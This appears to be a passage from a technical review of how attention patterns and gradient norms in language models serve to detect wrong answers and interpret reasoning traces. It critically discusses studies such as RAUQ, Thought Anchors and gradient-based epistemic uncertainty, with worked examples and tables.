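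The attention-based methods lost their advantage on questions about obscure facts and things that do not exist, where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Semantic entropy was the best detector on these questions, because a model without the relevant knowledge tends to invent something different each time. Across all the benchmarks, RAUQ and its variants scored about 0.79 to 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.76 for perplexity. They also needed only one answer per question, while semantic entropy needed ten.

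## Where the model looks as it reasons and answers

Two heads can have the same attention entropy and attend to different words. In the soda problem, for example, one head could put nearly all its weight on the total of 22 and another on a comma. Several groups have therefore studied where attention falls, mostly in models that write a marked reasoning trace and then a separate answer. In arithmetic, correct answers are associated with a recognizable attention pattern. Researchers were already debating whether such patterns show what the model used, and experiments that alter the trace or block attention to it provide only modest evidence that they do.

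### Maps from answer to trace

For an answer of $A$ tokens and a trace of $T$ tokens, each head produces an $A \times T$ table of attention weights, where $P_{ij}$ is the weight that answer token $i$ gives to trace token $j$. Software for running large models quickly usually discards these weights after use. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, recover them by passing the finished text through the model once more, which is fast compared with generating it token by token.

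In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such maps for three small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, using 100 problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. For each model, they added up the attention weight from answer tokens to each segment of the text, then averaged over all layers and heads. The trace received a substantial share, though less than the answer's own earlier tokens. The beginning marker, a typical attention sink, also received a noticeable share, and the question received relatively little.

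Sums like these tend to be larger for longer segments. If a text has 50 question tokens, 900 trace tokens and 50 answer tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly puts 90 percent of it on the trace, whatever the trace contains. Zhang and colleagues found heads that behave roughly like this in the early layers. The heads with the most answer-to-trace attention, which they call reasoning-focus heads, were mostly in the middle layers, for example layers 8 to 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, and segment length affected them less.

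The attention maps of individual reasoning-focus heads often contain a diagonal line, because the first answer tokens attend to the start of the trace and later ones attend further along. The line tends to stop near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the trace moves from a finished solution to checking it. Some maps have extra parallel lines where the trace contains a second solution or a check. Averaging over all heads would blur much of this detail.

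### Forward movement in correct solutions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, turned the diagonal into a measurement. They rescale each row of the map so that the trace weights sum to one, and then compute the average position those weights point to, the attention centroid:

$$\tilde P_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_k P_{ik}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde P_{ij}$$

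Suppose a trace has five tokens, at positions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An answer token places 0.10 of its attention on the first, 0.20 on the second and 0.10 on the third, with the other 0.60 on the question and the answer. Rescaled to sum to 1, the trace weights are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so the centroid is 0.4. Because the centroid is an average, it is 0.6 both for a token that splits its attention evenly between the first and last positions and for one that attends only to the middle position.

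In correct GSM8K solutions from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the centroid moved steadily forward as the answer progressed. Attention also returned repeatedly to a few steps, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. The forward movement remained visible when averaged over 100 correct solutions per model, and it appeared less regularly on MATH-500. In most incorrect solutions, attention was scattered and the centroid stayed in one region or jumped about.

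Three people then judged the maps of 200 randomly chosen solutions from the Llama-based model. They agreed on 197:

| Solution | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 159 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 23 |

The pattern appeared in 93 percent of the correct solutions and 12 percent of the incorrect ones. Using its presence as a yes-or-no score gives an AUROC of about 0.91. In a second set, the annotators found the pattern in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. These results are strong for a signal of this kind, but they depend on visual judgment and come from one model on easy arithmetic. They would also mean less if the annotators knew which solutions were correct. Because the solutions answered different questions, the test of how well the pattern predicts correctness didn't measure whether it can rank several attempts at the same question.

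Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of internal certainty, by analogy with psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking. The pattern may have a simpler explanation. These models usually restate their solution in the answer, and restating a tidy trace in order would produce a diagonal whether or not the model was certain. Traces full of reversals are harder to restate in order and may be more common on questions the model gets wrong. If so, the map measures how tidy the trace is, which anyone could also judge from the text.

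In their most interesting failure, the trace reached the right answer but the model then gave a wrong one. Grady gives Gage 8 red and 5 blue cubes, and the question is how many Gage has if he "had" 10 red and 12 blue. The trace wavers at length between 22 and 35 before settling on 35, the labeled answer. During the final answer, the centroid moved back and forth within one part of the trace, a warning sign that was visible in the map but not in the trace's conclusion. Chen and colleagues note that such cases are rare.

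### Scoring the pattern and steering toward it

To score a solution automatically, Chen and colleagues combine a geometric and a semantic part. The geometric part begins with the correlation between each answer token's relative position, $x_i = i/A$, and its centroid $y_i$. Correlation ignores the size of the movement, so a centroid that creeps steadily from 0.50 to 0.52 gets a perfect 1. A second measure therefore tests how close the path lies to the diagonal:

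$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

A centroid that stays in the middle of the trace still scores about 0.71 on this measure, so the correlation is also needed. A third measure is the share of short, overlapping stretches of the answer in which the most-attended positions move forward.

For the semantic part, outside models such as GPT-5 mark which spans of the trace are useful or correct and which are wrong or misleading. The score rises when attention goes to the useful spans and falls when it goes to the others. It is also higher when the first and last 5 percent of the trace get slightly more than proportional attention. Each measure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the final score is the average of the geometric measures plus the average of the semantic ones. Because the semantic half depends partly on a stronger model's judgment of the reasoning, the full score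 is not a purely internal signal.

Chen and colleagues used the score to improve steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states while it generates. The vector is the average hidden state over correct solutions minus the average over incorrect ones. Ordinary steering used 700 randomly chosen solutions of each kind. For their version, they started with 875 of each and discarded the correct solutions with the lowest scores and the incorrect ones with the highest.

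On GSM8K, the new version of steering helped the Llama-based model most, raising its score from 85.8 to 88.4 percent. Ordinary steering of the same type reached 87.5 percent. Across three models, three benchmarks and three kinds of steering, the new version beat the ordinary one by 0.6 to 1.4 points. On MATH-500, the difference was three to five problems. On 60 competition problems from the AIME, the Llama-based model solved 25 without steering, 27 with ordinary steering and 29 with the new version.

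Some of this small difference may come from the new version's use of separate vectors for the trace and the answer. When Chen and colleagues filtered the same 700 pairs that ordinary steering used, accuracy was about equal or slightly higher with a fifth fewer examples. Without the semantic measures, the Llama-based model scored 87.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 88.1 percent for the full score and 86.7 percent for ordinary steering of that type. The geometry of attention therefore seems to help somewhat without the outside model's labels. But steering changes the hidden states, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't show that more orderly attention caused it.

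### Preplan and anchor tokens

Li and colleagues looked for a pattern across the whole generated text rather than between trace and answer. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no instruction training, on GSM8K problems and computed how far back each head attends on average. They then averaged the attention maps of the most local heads (for instance, the 30 percent with the shortest average distance) and, separately, those of the most global heads.

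From the local map they compute the windowed average attention distance, or WAAD, for each token $t$:

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar A^{\,\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

where $\bar A^{\,\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}$ is the average weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $W$ is a limit, usually 10, that keeps very distant tokens from dominating. If a token gives 0.6 of its weight to its predecessor and 0.4 to a word 50 tokens back, its WAAD is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. The value stays low inside a familiar phrase and peaks where a new phrase begins. Li and colleagues call the tokens at these peaks preplan tokens.

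From the global map they compute future attention influence, or FAI, the average weight that a token $s$ receives from later tokens:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar A^{\,\mathrm{glob}}_{t,s}$$

The set $\mathcal{T}(s)$ usually contains the generated tokens 10 to 100 positions after $s$. Tokens with high FAI, called anchor tokens, are often definitions, intermediate results or decisions. Li and colleagues describe a two-step rhythm in which the model attends further back to begin a phrase, then produces an anchor token that later tokens attend to.

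On 70 problems, 53 percent of FAI peaks coincided with a WAAD peak or came just after one, compared with 37 percent when the peaks were placed at random, so the rhythm is only a tendency. Average next-token entropy was 0.36 at WAAD peaks and 0.24 at random positions, which means WAAD partly measures the same thing as output confidence.

FAI is also very similar to Binkowski and colleagues' sink score, since both average the attention a token receives from later text. Li and colleagues call heavily attended tokens anchors of the reasoning, but Binkowski and colleagues found that many of them are whitespace and punctuation. To test their anchors, Li and colleagues replaced single tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The share of content words that the new continuation had in common with the original averaged 0.53 after a change at a high-FAI token and 0.63 after a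 change at a low-FAI one. The high-FAI change had the larger effect in 87 percent of trials. This is evidence that FAI finds influential tokens. Li and colleagues also conclude that anchoring causally governs the model's planning, but they changed the tokens, not the attention paid to them. Replacing a number or a verb would redirect the text more than replacing a filler word, regardless of how much attention each receives.

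The metrics were more useful in training. Reinforcement learning normally gives every token of a successful attempt equal credit. Li and colleagues multiplied the credit for preplan and anchor tokens by up to 1.5. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 52.6 to 63.1 percent. The same boost gave 57.7 percent when applied to high-entropy tokens and 55.0 percent when applied to random tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 43.2 percent, compared with 40.1 percent when high-entropy tokens were boosted. Boosting the tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the average to 33.1 percent. These results don't show whether a trace with clear anchors is more likely to be correct.

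### An error that attention seemed to explain

A failure analyzed by Zhang and colleagues illustrates how easy it is to read too much into an attention map. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to simplify $4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$ into the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct result is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model answered $6r^2 - 4r$. Its trace states that "C is 0", which the surrounding text does not justify. When attention is averaged over all heads, the tokens of that statement attend mostly to their neighbors. One reasoning-focus head gives about five times the average weight to an earlier sentence, "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that".

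Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the vanished $r^3$ term with the constant. But the trace had already lost the constant. Just before the sentence about $0r^3$, it gives the combined expression as $0r^3 + 6r^2 - 4r$, without the −24, so "C is 0" is correct for that expression. The head picked out text related to the statement, but the mistake came earlier, and the map led to a plausible explanation of the wrong step.

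### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about such interpretations before reasoning models existed. Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they worked with simple recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, not transformers. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter identify two premises in Jain and Wallace's argument.

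Jain and Wallace assumed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, such as gradients. They found that the agreement was often weak. But weak agreement counts against attention only if the other measures are right, and two measures can disagree because they define importance differently.

Deleting words is a more direct test. Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than attention weights alone. The gradient measures how much the output depends on a given weight, which neither attention weights alone nor HeadEntropy captures.

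The other premise, exclusivity, is that attention weights cannot be the explanation for a prediction if quite different weights would lead to the same one. Jain and Wallace searched for such alternatives and found them. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search treated each weight as independent of the parameters that compute it, so the trained model might never produce the alternative weights on any input. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also reports their argument that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

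The detachment objection is good, because a model's response to weights it could never produce is weak evidence of how it normally works. But the objection only removes an argument against attention. Even if no alternative weights exist, a large weight on a reasoning step doesn't establish that the answer depended on that step, which is what someone checking the trace wants to know.

Attention weights also ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, the same problem that attention sinks cause for measures of spread. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead:

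$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector from position $j$. The centroid and FAI both use plain weights. Rescaling the rows of an answer-to-trace map removes a sink at the start of the prompt but not one at a comma inside the trace. Even the corrected measure describes positions and not words, because by the middle layers the hidden state at a position also contains information from earlier ones. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several repairs of this kind and cites a blunter question from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should rely on attention when other methods already measure a word's importance.

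### A control with shuffled traces

An answer token might also attend to the trace simply because of where the trace is. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested this by shuffling the sentences of each trace and measuring attention from the final answer token again. They treat the difference between the real and the shuffled trace as a sign that the model processes the content, and whatever remains after shuffling as an effect of position. They used 50 examples for each of five tasks and three models, and found these differences in percentage points:

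| Model | GSM8K | Everyday questions | Science questions | Film reviews | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 8 | 12 | 19 | 3 |

The two larger models respond more to shuffling than the smallest one. Basu and Chakraborty label a difference of 7 points or more "semantic" and a smaller one "positional", but they chose that threshold after seeing the data, and on GSM8K the difference for both larger models is exactly 7 points. They also don't precisely define the "attention drop" they measure. One of its values for a shuffled trace is −2 percent, so it can't be a plain share of attention.

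A more basic problem is that shuffling keeps all the content. A model that looked up the total of 22 in the soda trace could find it wherever it appeared, and its attention to the trace might not change. The control therefore measures sensitivity to the order of the sentences rather than their content. In Basu and Chakraborty's results, Qwen3-0.6B showed no difference on GSM8K, yet deleting a single sentence from its trace changed the answer 55 percent of the time, which is hard to explain if the content of the sentences has no effect on the model. Inserting a trace from a different problem would test the effect of content better.

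In a side experiment with 15 GSM8K examples, the final answer token of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model had 29 percent of its attention on the trace and 71 percent on the question. Zhang and colleagues, however, found relatively little attention to the question in the same model. They averaged over all answer tokens, used harder problems and counted the beginning marker separately, any of which could reverse the result.

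### Attention compared with interventions

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on part of a trace is to change that part. Zhang and colleagues did this with pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They used activation patching, copying the hidden state of the trace token that gives the answer from one run into the other. On their scale, 0 means that the final answer was unaffected and 1 means that the model's preference changed completely. In their main example the effect reached about 0.5, roughly where the model would be undecided if both original preferences were equally strong.

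The effect of patching the trace token faded in the middle layers, where patching the last answer tokens began to have an effect. This suggests that information moves from the trace to the answer in about the same layers that contain the reasoning-focus heads. However, Zhang and colleagues did not patch individual heads, and the token they changed was the trace's stated conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry a conclusion from the trace into its answer, but not that it used the steps leading to that conclusion.

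In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested sentences in three ways, using 20 traces from 10 MATH problems and a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. First, they used resampling. At each sentence, they had the model generate 100 alternative continuations, kept those whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original, and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed. Second, they looked for attention heads in which a few sentences receive far more attention from later text than others do, and called these receiver heads. Third, they blocked attention to one sentence and measured the effect on every later sentence.

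In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. Sentence 13 of the trace then proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and the correct answer of 19. The 20-bit count was too high because the first digit needs only three bits. Resampling identified sentence 13 as the most important in the trace, although it contains no calculation. Its effect disappeared when the experimenters forced the model to answer immediately after it. Blocking attention revealed other links, such as the effect of the sentence that first questions the 20-bit answer on the later sentence that explains the discrepancy.

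Over the whole set, sentences that make plans or express doubt influenced the final answer more than calculations, which were the most common type. Receiver heads also attended more to planning and doubting sentences. But the two measures agreed only weakly on individual sentences. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences was 0.22 with resampling and 0.19 with blocked attention, where 1 is perfect agreement. With resampling, the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is probably real but too weak to identify the important sentences by attention alone.

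Some disagreement is to be expected, because a sentence can matter through the text it leads to even if no later token attends to it. Sentence 13, for example, caused the model to write out the decimal conversion, and after that the model could attend to the result and ignore the proposal. Each intervention also has weaknesses. Blocking attention puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, and resampling can miss a sentence's importance if the model would have supplied the same content later anyway.

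Position also affects attention scores. Later sentences share attention with more predecessors, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer to the text that follows them, which raises them. Bogdan and colleagues ignored attention between sentences fewer than five apart and found no sign that position explained their results, but they made no other correction for position. Different ways of choosing heads give similar anchors. Li and colleagues found that FAI peaks from receiver heads and from their own global heads coincided 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent by chance.

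Finally, Bogdan and colleagues disabled the receiver heads and ran the model on 32 MATH problems, 16 times each. Normal accuracy was 64 percent. Disabling 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no significant difference. Disabling 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, while disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37 percent. The receiver heads therefore matter more than the others, but most of the drop in accuracy came from losing about a quarter of the model's heads, regardless of type.

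## Gradient size as a measure of uncertainty

The norm of a gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in all its parameters at once, whereas disabling attention heads or blocking attention to a sentence tests one change at a time. Several groups have proposed the gradient norm as a measure of uncertainty, reasoning that a well-learned answer shouldn't be very sensitive to the exact parameter values. But much of the norm reflects output confidence, and on its own it has been little better than guessing at predicting which answers to factual questions are correct.

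### The output layer

A gradient score depends on which quantity its designer differentiates, and with respect to which parameters. The simplest case differentiates the training loss $-\log p_y$ for the token $y$ that the model has just generated, with respect to only the output matrix $W$. This matrix turns the last hidden state $h$ into the logits $z = Wh$. The loss treats the model's own token as if it were correct. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) used the same loss for classifiers and measured its gradient for single layers or for the whole network.

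When the logit $z_i$ rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate $p_i$, except that the rate for the generated token is $p_y - 1$. In vector form the rates are $p - e_y$, where the one-hot vector $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Row $i$ of the matrix affects only logit $i$, and it does so through $h$, so the gradient for that row is $h$ multiplied by the $i$th rate. Adding up the squares of all the entries and taking the root gives

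$$\lVert \nabla_W(-\log p_y) \rVert = \lVert p - e_y \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert$$

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derived this formula in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* to choose which examples people should label.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and generates the first of them. If $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, then $p - e_y = (-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, which has length $\sqrt{0.14} = 0.374$. If $p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the length is $\sqrt{0.0006} = 0.024$. The first factor, the length of $p - e_y$, is about fifteen times smaller in the second case because the token is more probable. The calculation does not depend on whether the token is right.

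It is also almost entirely a function of that one probability. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the bounds that Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, derive imply

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1 - p_y) \;\le\; \lVert p - e_y \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$$

With Qwen3's 151,669 tokens, the length is therefore between 1 and 1.41 times $1 - p_y$. It is near the top of that range when one other token has all the remaining probability and near the bottom when that probability is spread over many tokens. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a roughly standard length just before the output matrix, so the other factor, $\lVert h \rVert$, usually varies less, and this part of the gradient is a rescaled measure of output confidence.

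Entropy behaves similarly. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, prove that the ratio of the logarithm of $\lVert p - e_y \rVert$ to the logarithm of the next-token entropy approaches 1 as $p_y$ approaches 1. The convergence is slow. In the example above, entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.11, a factor of seven. But when they plotted the tokens of two answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gradient norm over all parameters also rose with entropy in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. They then used entropy as a substitute for the gradient norm because it takes less compute.

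The probability-weighted average of the squared gradient norm, over every token the model might have generated, is $(1 - \sum_i p_i^2)\lVert h \rVert^2$. The expression in brackets, computed here from the output distribution, is the same one HeadEntropy uses to measure the spread of attention weights.

In training, the gradient is good at exposing errors because the correct token is available. If the second token were the correct one in the confident example, the first factor would be 1.39 instead of 0.024. Ash and colleagues show that the model's own top choice always gives the smallest norm of any label. A check that must use the model's choice in place of the correct token therefore produces the smallest norm possible, which is the result most favorable to the model.

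### What deeper layers could add

The chain rule splits the gradient in a similar way for all the other parameters. When only two next tokens are plausible, the gradient of the first one's log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_1 = (1 - p_1)\, \nabla_\theta (z_1 - z_2)$$

The first factor is output confidence again. The second is how sensitive the margin between the two logits is to every parameter in the model, which the probabilities do not reveal. Two tokens could both have a probability of 0.7 but very different gradient norms, if a slight change to the parameters would change one margin much more than the other. Any information a gradient adds beyond confidence has to come from the second factor.

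Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect gradient size to add little information beyond $p_y$, the probability the model assigns to output $y$. If each layer can stretch or shrink a small change only within fixed limits, the size of the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1 - p_y$. But these limits multiply from layer to layer, so they soon become loose. With 30 layers that each scale a change by between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper limit is more than 400 times the lower one.

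Their measurements are better evidence. While training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, they sorted tokens into four groups by probability and found that the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p_y$. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) similarly argues that the final layer of a neural network accounts for most of the variation in gradient norm between examples, because initialization and normalization keep the other layers' contributions fairly even. Neither result rules out useful differences between tokens of equal probability, which a comparison between groups would hide.

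### One loss, two opposite readings

Most early work on gradient norms was about detecting images unlike a classifier's training images, which is a different task from detecting wrong answers. Lee and AlRegib reasoned in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) that a trained model needs only small updates for familiar inputs, so a large gradient should indicate an unfamiliar one. Huang, Geng and Li, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), instead expected larger gradients for familiar inputs.

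Their score, GradNorm, is the size of the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the model's output. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, point out that Lee and AlRegib had used essentially the same loss. The two groups could disagree about whether larger gradients mean more or less uncertainty without their results conflicting, because Lee and AlRegib passed the gradient norms to a trained classifier, which could learn either relationship from examples.

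For GradNorm, the derivative with respect to the logits is $p - u$, where every entry of $u$ is $1/C$ for $C$ classes. A familiar image usually gets a confident prediction, which is far from uniform, so its norm is large. The table compares the first factor for several quantities, using the two distributions from above:

| Quantity differentiated | $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ | $p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ |
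|---|---|---|
| Loss, first token as target | 0.374 | 0.024 |
| Loss, second token as target | 1.068 | 1.393 |
| Divergence from uniform | 0.455 | 0.792 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.262 | 0.024 |

A large gradient can mean high or low confidence, depending on which quantity is differentiated. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the uniform target with the predicted class. Familiar images then had the smaller gradients, and detection of unfamiliar images became much worse.

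GradNorm adds up absolute values instead of squares, but it is also the product of the last hidden vector's size and an output factor. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, Huang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.863 for detecting images from four other collections. The hidden-vector factor alone reached 0.747 and the output factor alone 0.817. Using all the network's parameters instead of only the last layer's lowered the result to 0.811.

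Igoe and colleagues concluded that the gradient itself was unnecessary. On six pairings of small image datasets, GradNorm averaged 0.906 and its output factor alone averaged 0.935. On the ImageNet test, the hidden vector did help, but multiplying its size by a standard score computed from the logits gave 0.879 without differentiation, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm in their rerun. They also built a score whose loss included familiar training images, so that fitting it would require the network to learn a real mapping from images to classes. If gradients revealed missing knowledge in the deeper layers, the whole network should have done better on this score than the last layer alone, but it reached 0.787 and the last layer reached 0.925.

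These experiments used image classifiers with one output per image, so they don't establish how well gradients measure uncertainty in generated text. They do set a standard for claims that gradients measure uncertainty: a gradient norm has to do so better than the confidence and hidden-state length it contains.

The last row of the table is the case that matters for the rest of this section. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

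$$\nabla_\theta\, p_y = p_y \, \nabla_\theta \log p_y$$

With two plausible tokens, the gradient of the answer's probability $p_1$ is $p_1(1 - p_1)$ times the gradient of the margin, so it is small for a confident answer, right or wrong, and also for a very improbable one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) supports a related method that weights each class's gradient by that class's probability. It shows that the expected gradient norm can serve as an upper bound on the uncertainty measured by making small random changes to the model.

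### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) explains two kinds of uncertainty using an unfamiliar coin. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you couldn't predict the next flip. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task and can't be reduced with more data. After only a few flips, you also don't know whether the coin is fair. This epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and shrinks as you flip the coin more.

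For a neural network, the equivalent of not knowing the coin's bias is that many settings of the parameters would fit the training data about equally well. Training produces only one of them. If the others would give an answer quite different probabilities, the data did not determine that answer. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the total variance splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\,p\,]}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad p = p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

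Suppose only two settings are plausible. If both give the answer a probability of 0.7, the aleatoric term is 0.21 and the epistemic term is zero. If one gives 0.5 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.7 and the total still 0.21, but 0.17 of it is aleatoric and 0.04 is epistemic.

### From parameter variance to a gradient norm

Computing the epistemic term directly would require many trained copies of a model. Grünefeld and colleagues replace them with two approximations. The first is a Taylor expansion, which treats the probability as a straight-line function of the parameters near the trained values $\theta^*$:

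$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*), \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p \,\big|_{\theta^*}$$

Only the second term varies with $\theta$, so the variance of the probability is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, which describes how far the parameters could move, alone or together, without making the model fit its training data much worse. For a model with 8.2 billion parameters, this matrix has about $7 \times 10^{19}$ entries, and estimating it properly requires the training data.

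The second approximation is isotropy, which assumes that every parameter is equally uncertain and independent of the others. Then $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ is unknown, but it doesn't affect the ranking of answers from a single model, so Grünefeld and colleagues set it to 1. The same expansion reduces the aleatoric term to $p(1-p)$ at the trained parameters.

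For an answer of several tokens, the gradient norm of the mean token probability depends on the directions of the tokens' gradients as well as their sizes, so it can differ from the average of the tokens' own gradient norms. If two tokens have gradients of length 1, the squared norm of the average gradient is 1 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they are opposite. Grünefeld and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it lets the estimate reflect uncertainty about the answer as a whole. But with $T$ such gradients at right angles to one another, the squared norm is $1/T$, so a long answer can look less uncertain than a short one just because it is longer.

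### The isotropy assumption

Assuming isotropy is the weakest step. Suppose the training data leaves one of a model's two parameters with a variance of 0.0001 and the other with a variance of 0.01. An answer that depends only on the first, with $g = (1, 0)$, has an epistemic variance of 0.0001. An answer that depends only on the second, with $g = (0, 1)$, has a variance of 0.01, which is a hundred times larger, but both have a gradient norm of 1. The covariance matrix represents how tightly the data constrains the parameters. Isotropy removes that information, so the gradient norm reflects only how sensitive the answer is to the parameters.

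Grünefeld and colleagues answer that the available alternatives could be worse. Without the original training data, the covariance has to be estimated from substitute text, which makes the model look certain about whatever that text covers. They demonstrated this with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, using a covariance built from four broad subject areas as the reference. The uncertainty ranking under isotropy had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference ranking, while covariances built from a single subject area gave 0.920 to 0.962. The experiment covered only the final classification layer, where the gradient is confidence times hidden-state length.

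They also argue that the isotropy assumption becomes more accurate in large networks. The loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in almost all others. Inverting the curvature to get a covariance requires adding a small constant for stability, and that constant dominates in the flat directions, which makes the result close to a multiple of the identity. But a particular answer's gradient may point in the few remaining directions, because training constrains a model most in the directions that affect its predictions.

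Grünefeld and colleagues also cite work showing that ordinary training tends to shrink the loss gradients of the examples a model learns from. If so, a small gradient would itself be evidence that the model was trained on relevant data, even without the covariance.

### Checks against sampled parameters

Researchers can compute the true epistemic variance for very small networks. Grünefeld and colleagues did this for networks that classify points on a plane. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw many parameter settings in proportion to their plausibility, then measured how much the predictions varied between them. With two classes, the rank correlation between the squared gradient norm and this variance was 0.99 for a straight boundary, 0.68 for a checkerboard-like pattern and 0.44 for concentric rings. With several classes, it was between 0.91 and 0.97.

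In a regression task with a curved function, the gradient norm reached a correlation of 0.81, while a version that kept the estimated covariance reached 0.97, so the error there came from assuming isotropy. On the two-class rings, keeping the covariance raised the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.46. The error in that case probably comes from something both versions share, such as the straight-line approximation.

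On a separate series of ring problems with increasingly large networks, the rank correlation began at 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell to a low of 0.66 with about 17,000, and recovered to 0.87 with about a million. For networks of up to 67 million parameters, the group used a reference method that needs less computation and got rank correlations of at least 0.96. This high agreement is less surprising because the method assumes that the parameters vary independently, which is half of the isotropy assumption. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the values, fell from 0.79 at 266,000 parameters to 0.70 at the largest size. Grünefeld and colleagues expect the approximation to keep improving up to the size of language models, but these figures give only mixed support for that.

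### Predicting correct answers

They then tested the squared gradient norm on compressed versions of four language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm (epistemic) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
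| $p(1-p)$ (aleatoric) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0.52 | 0.51 |

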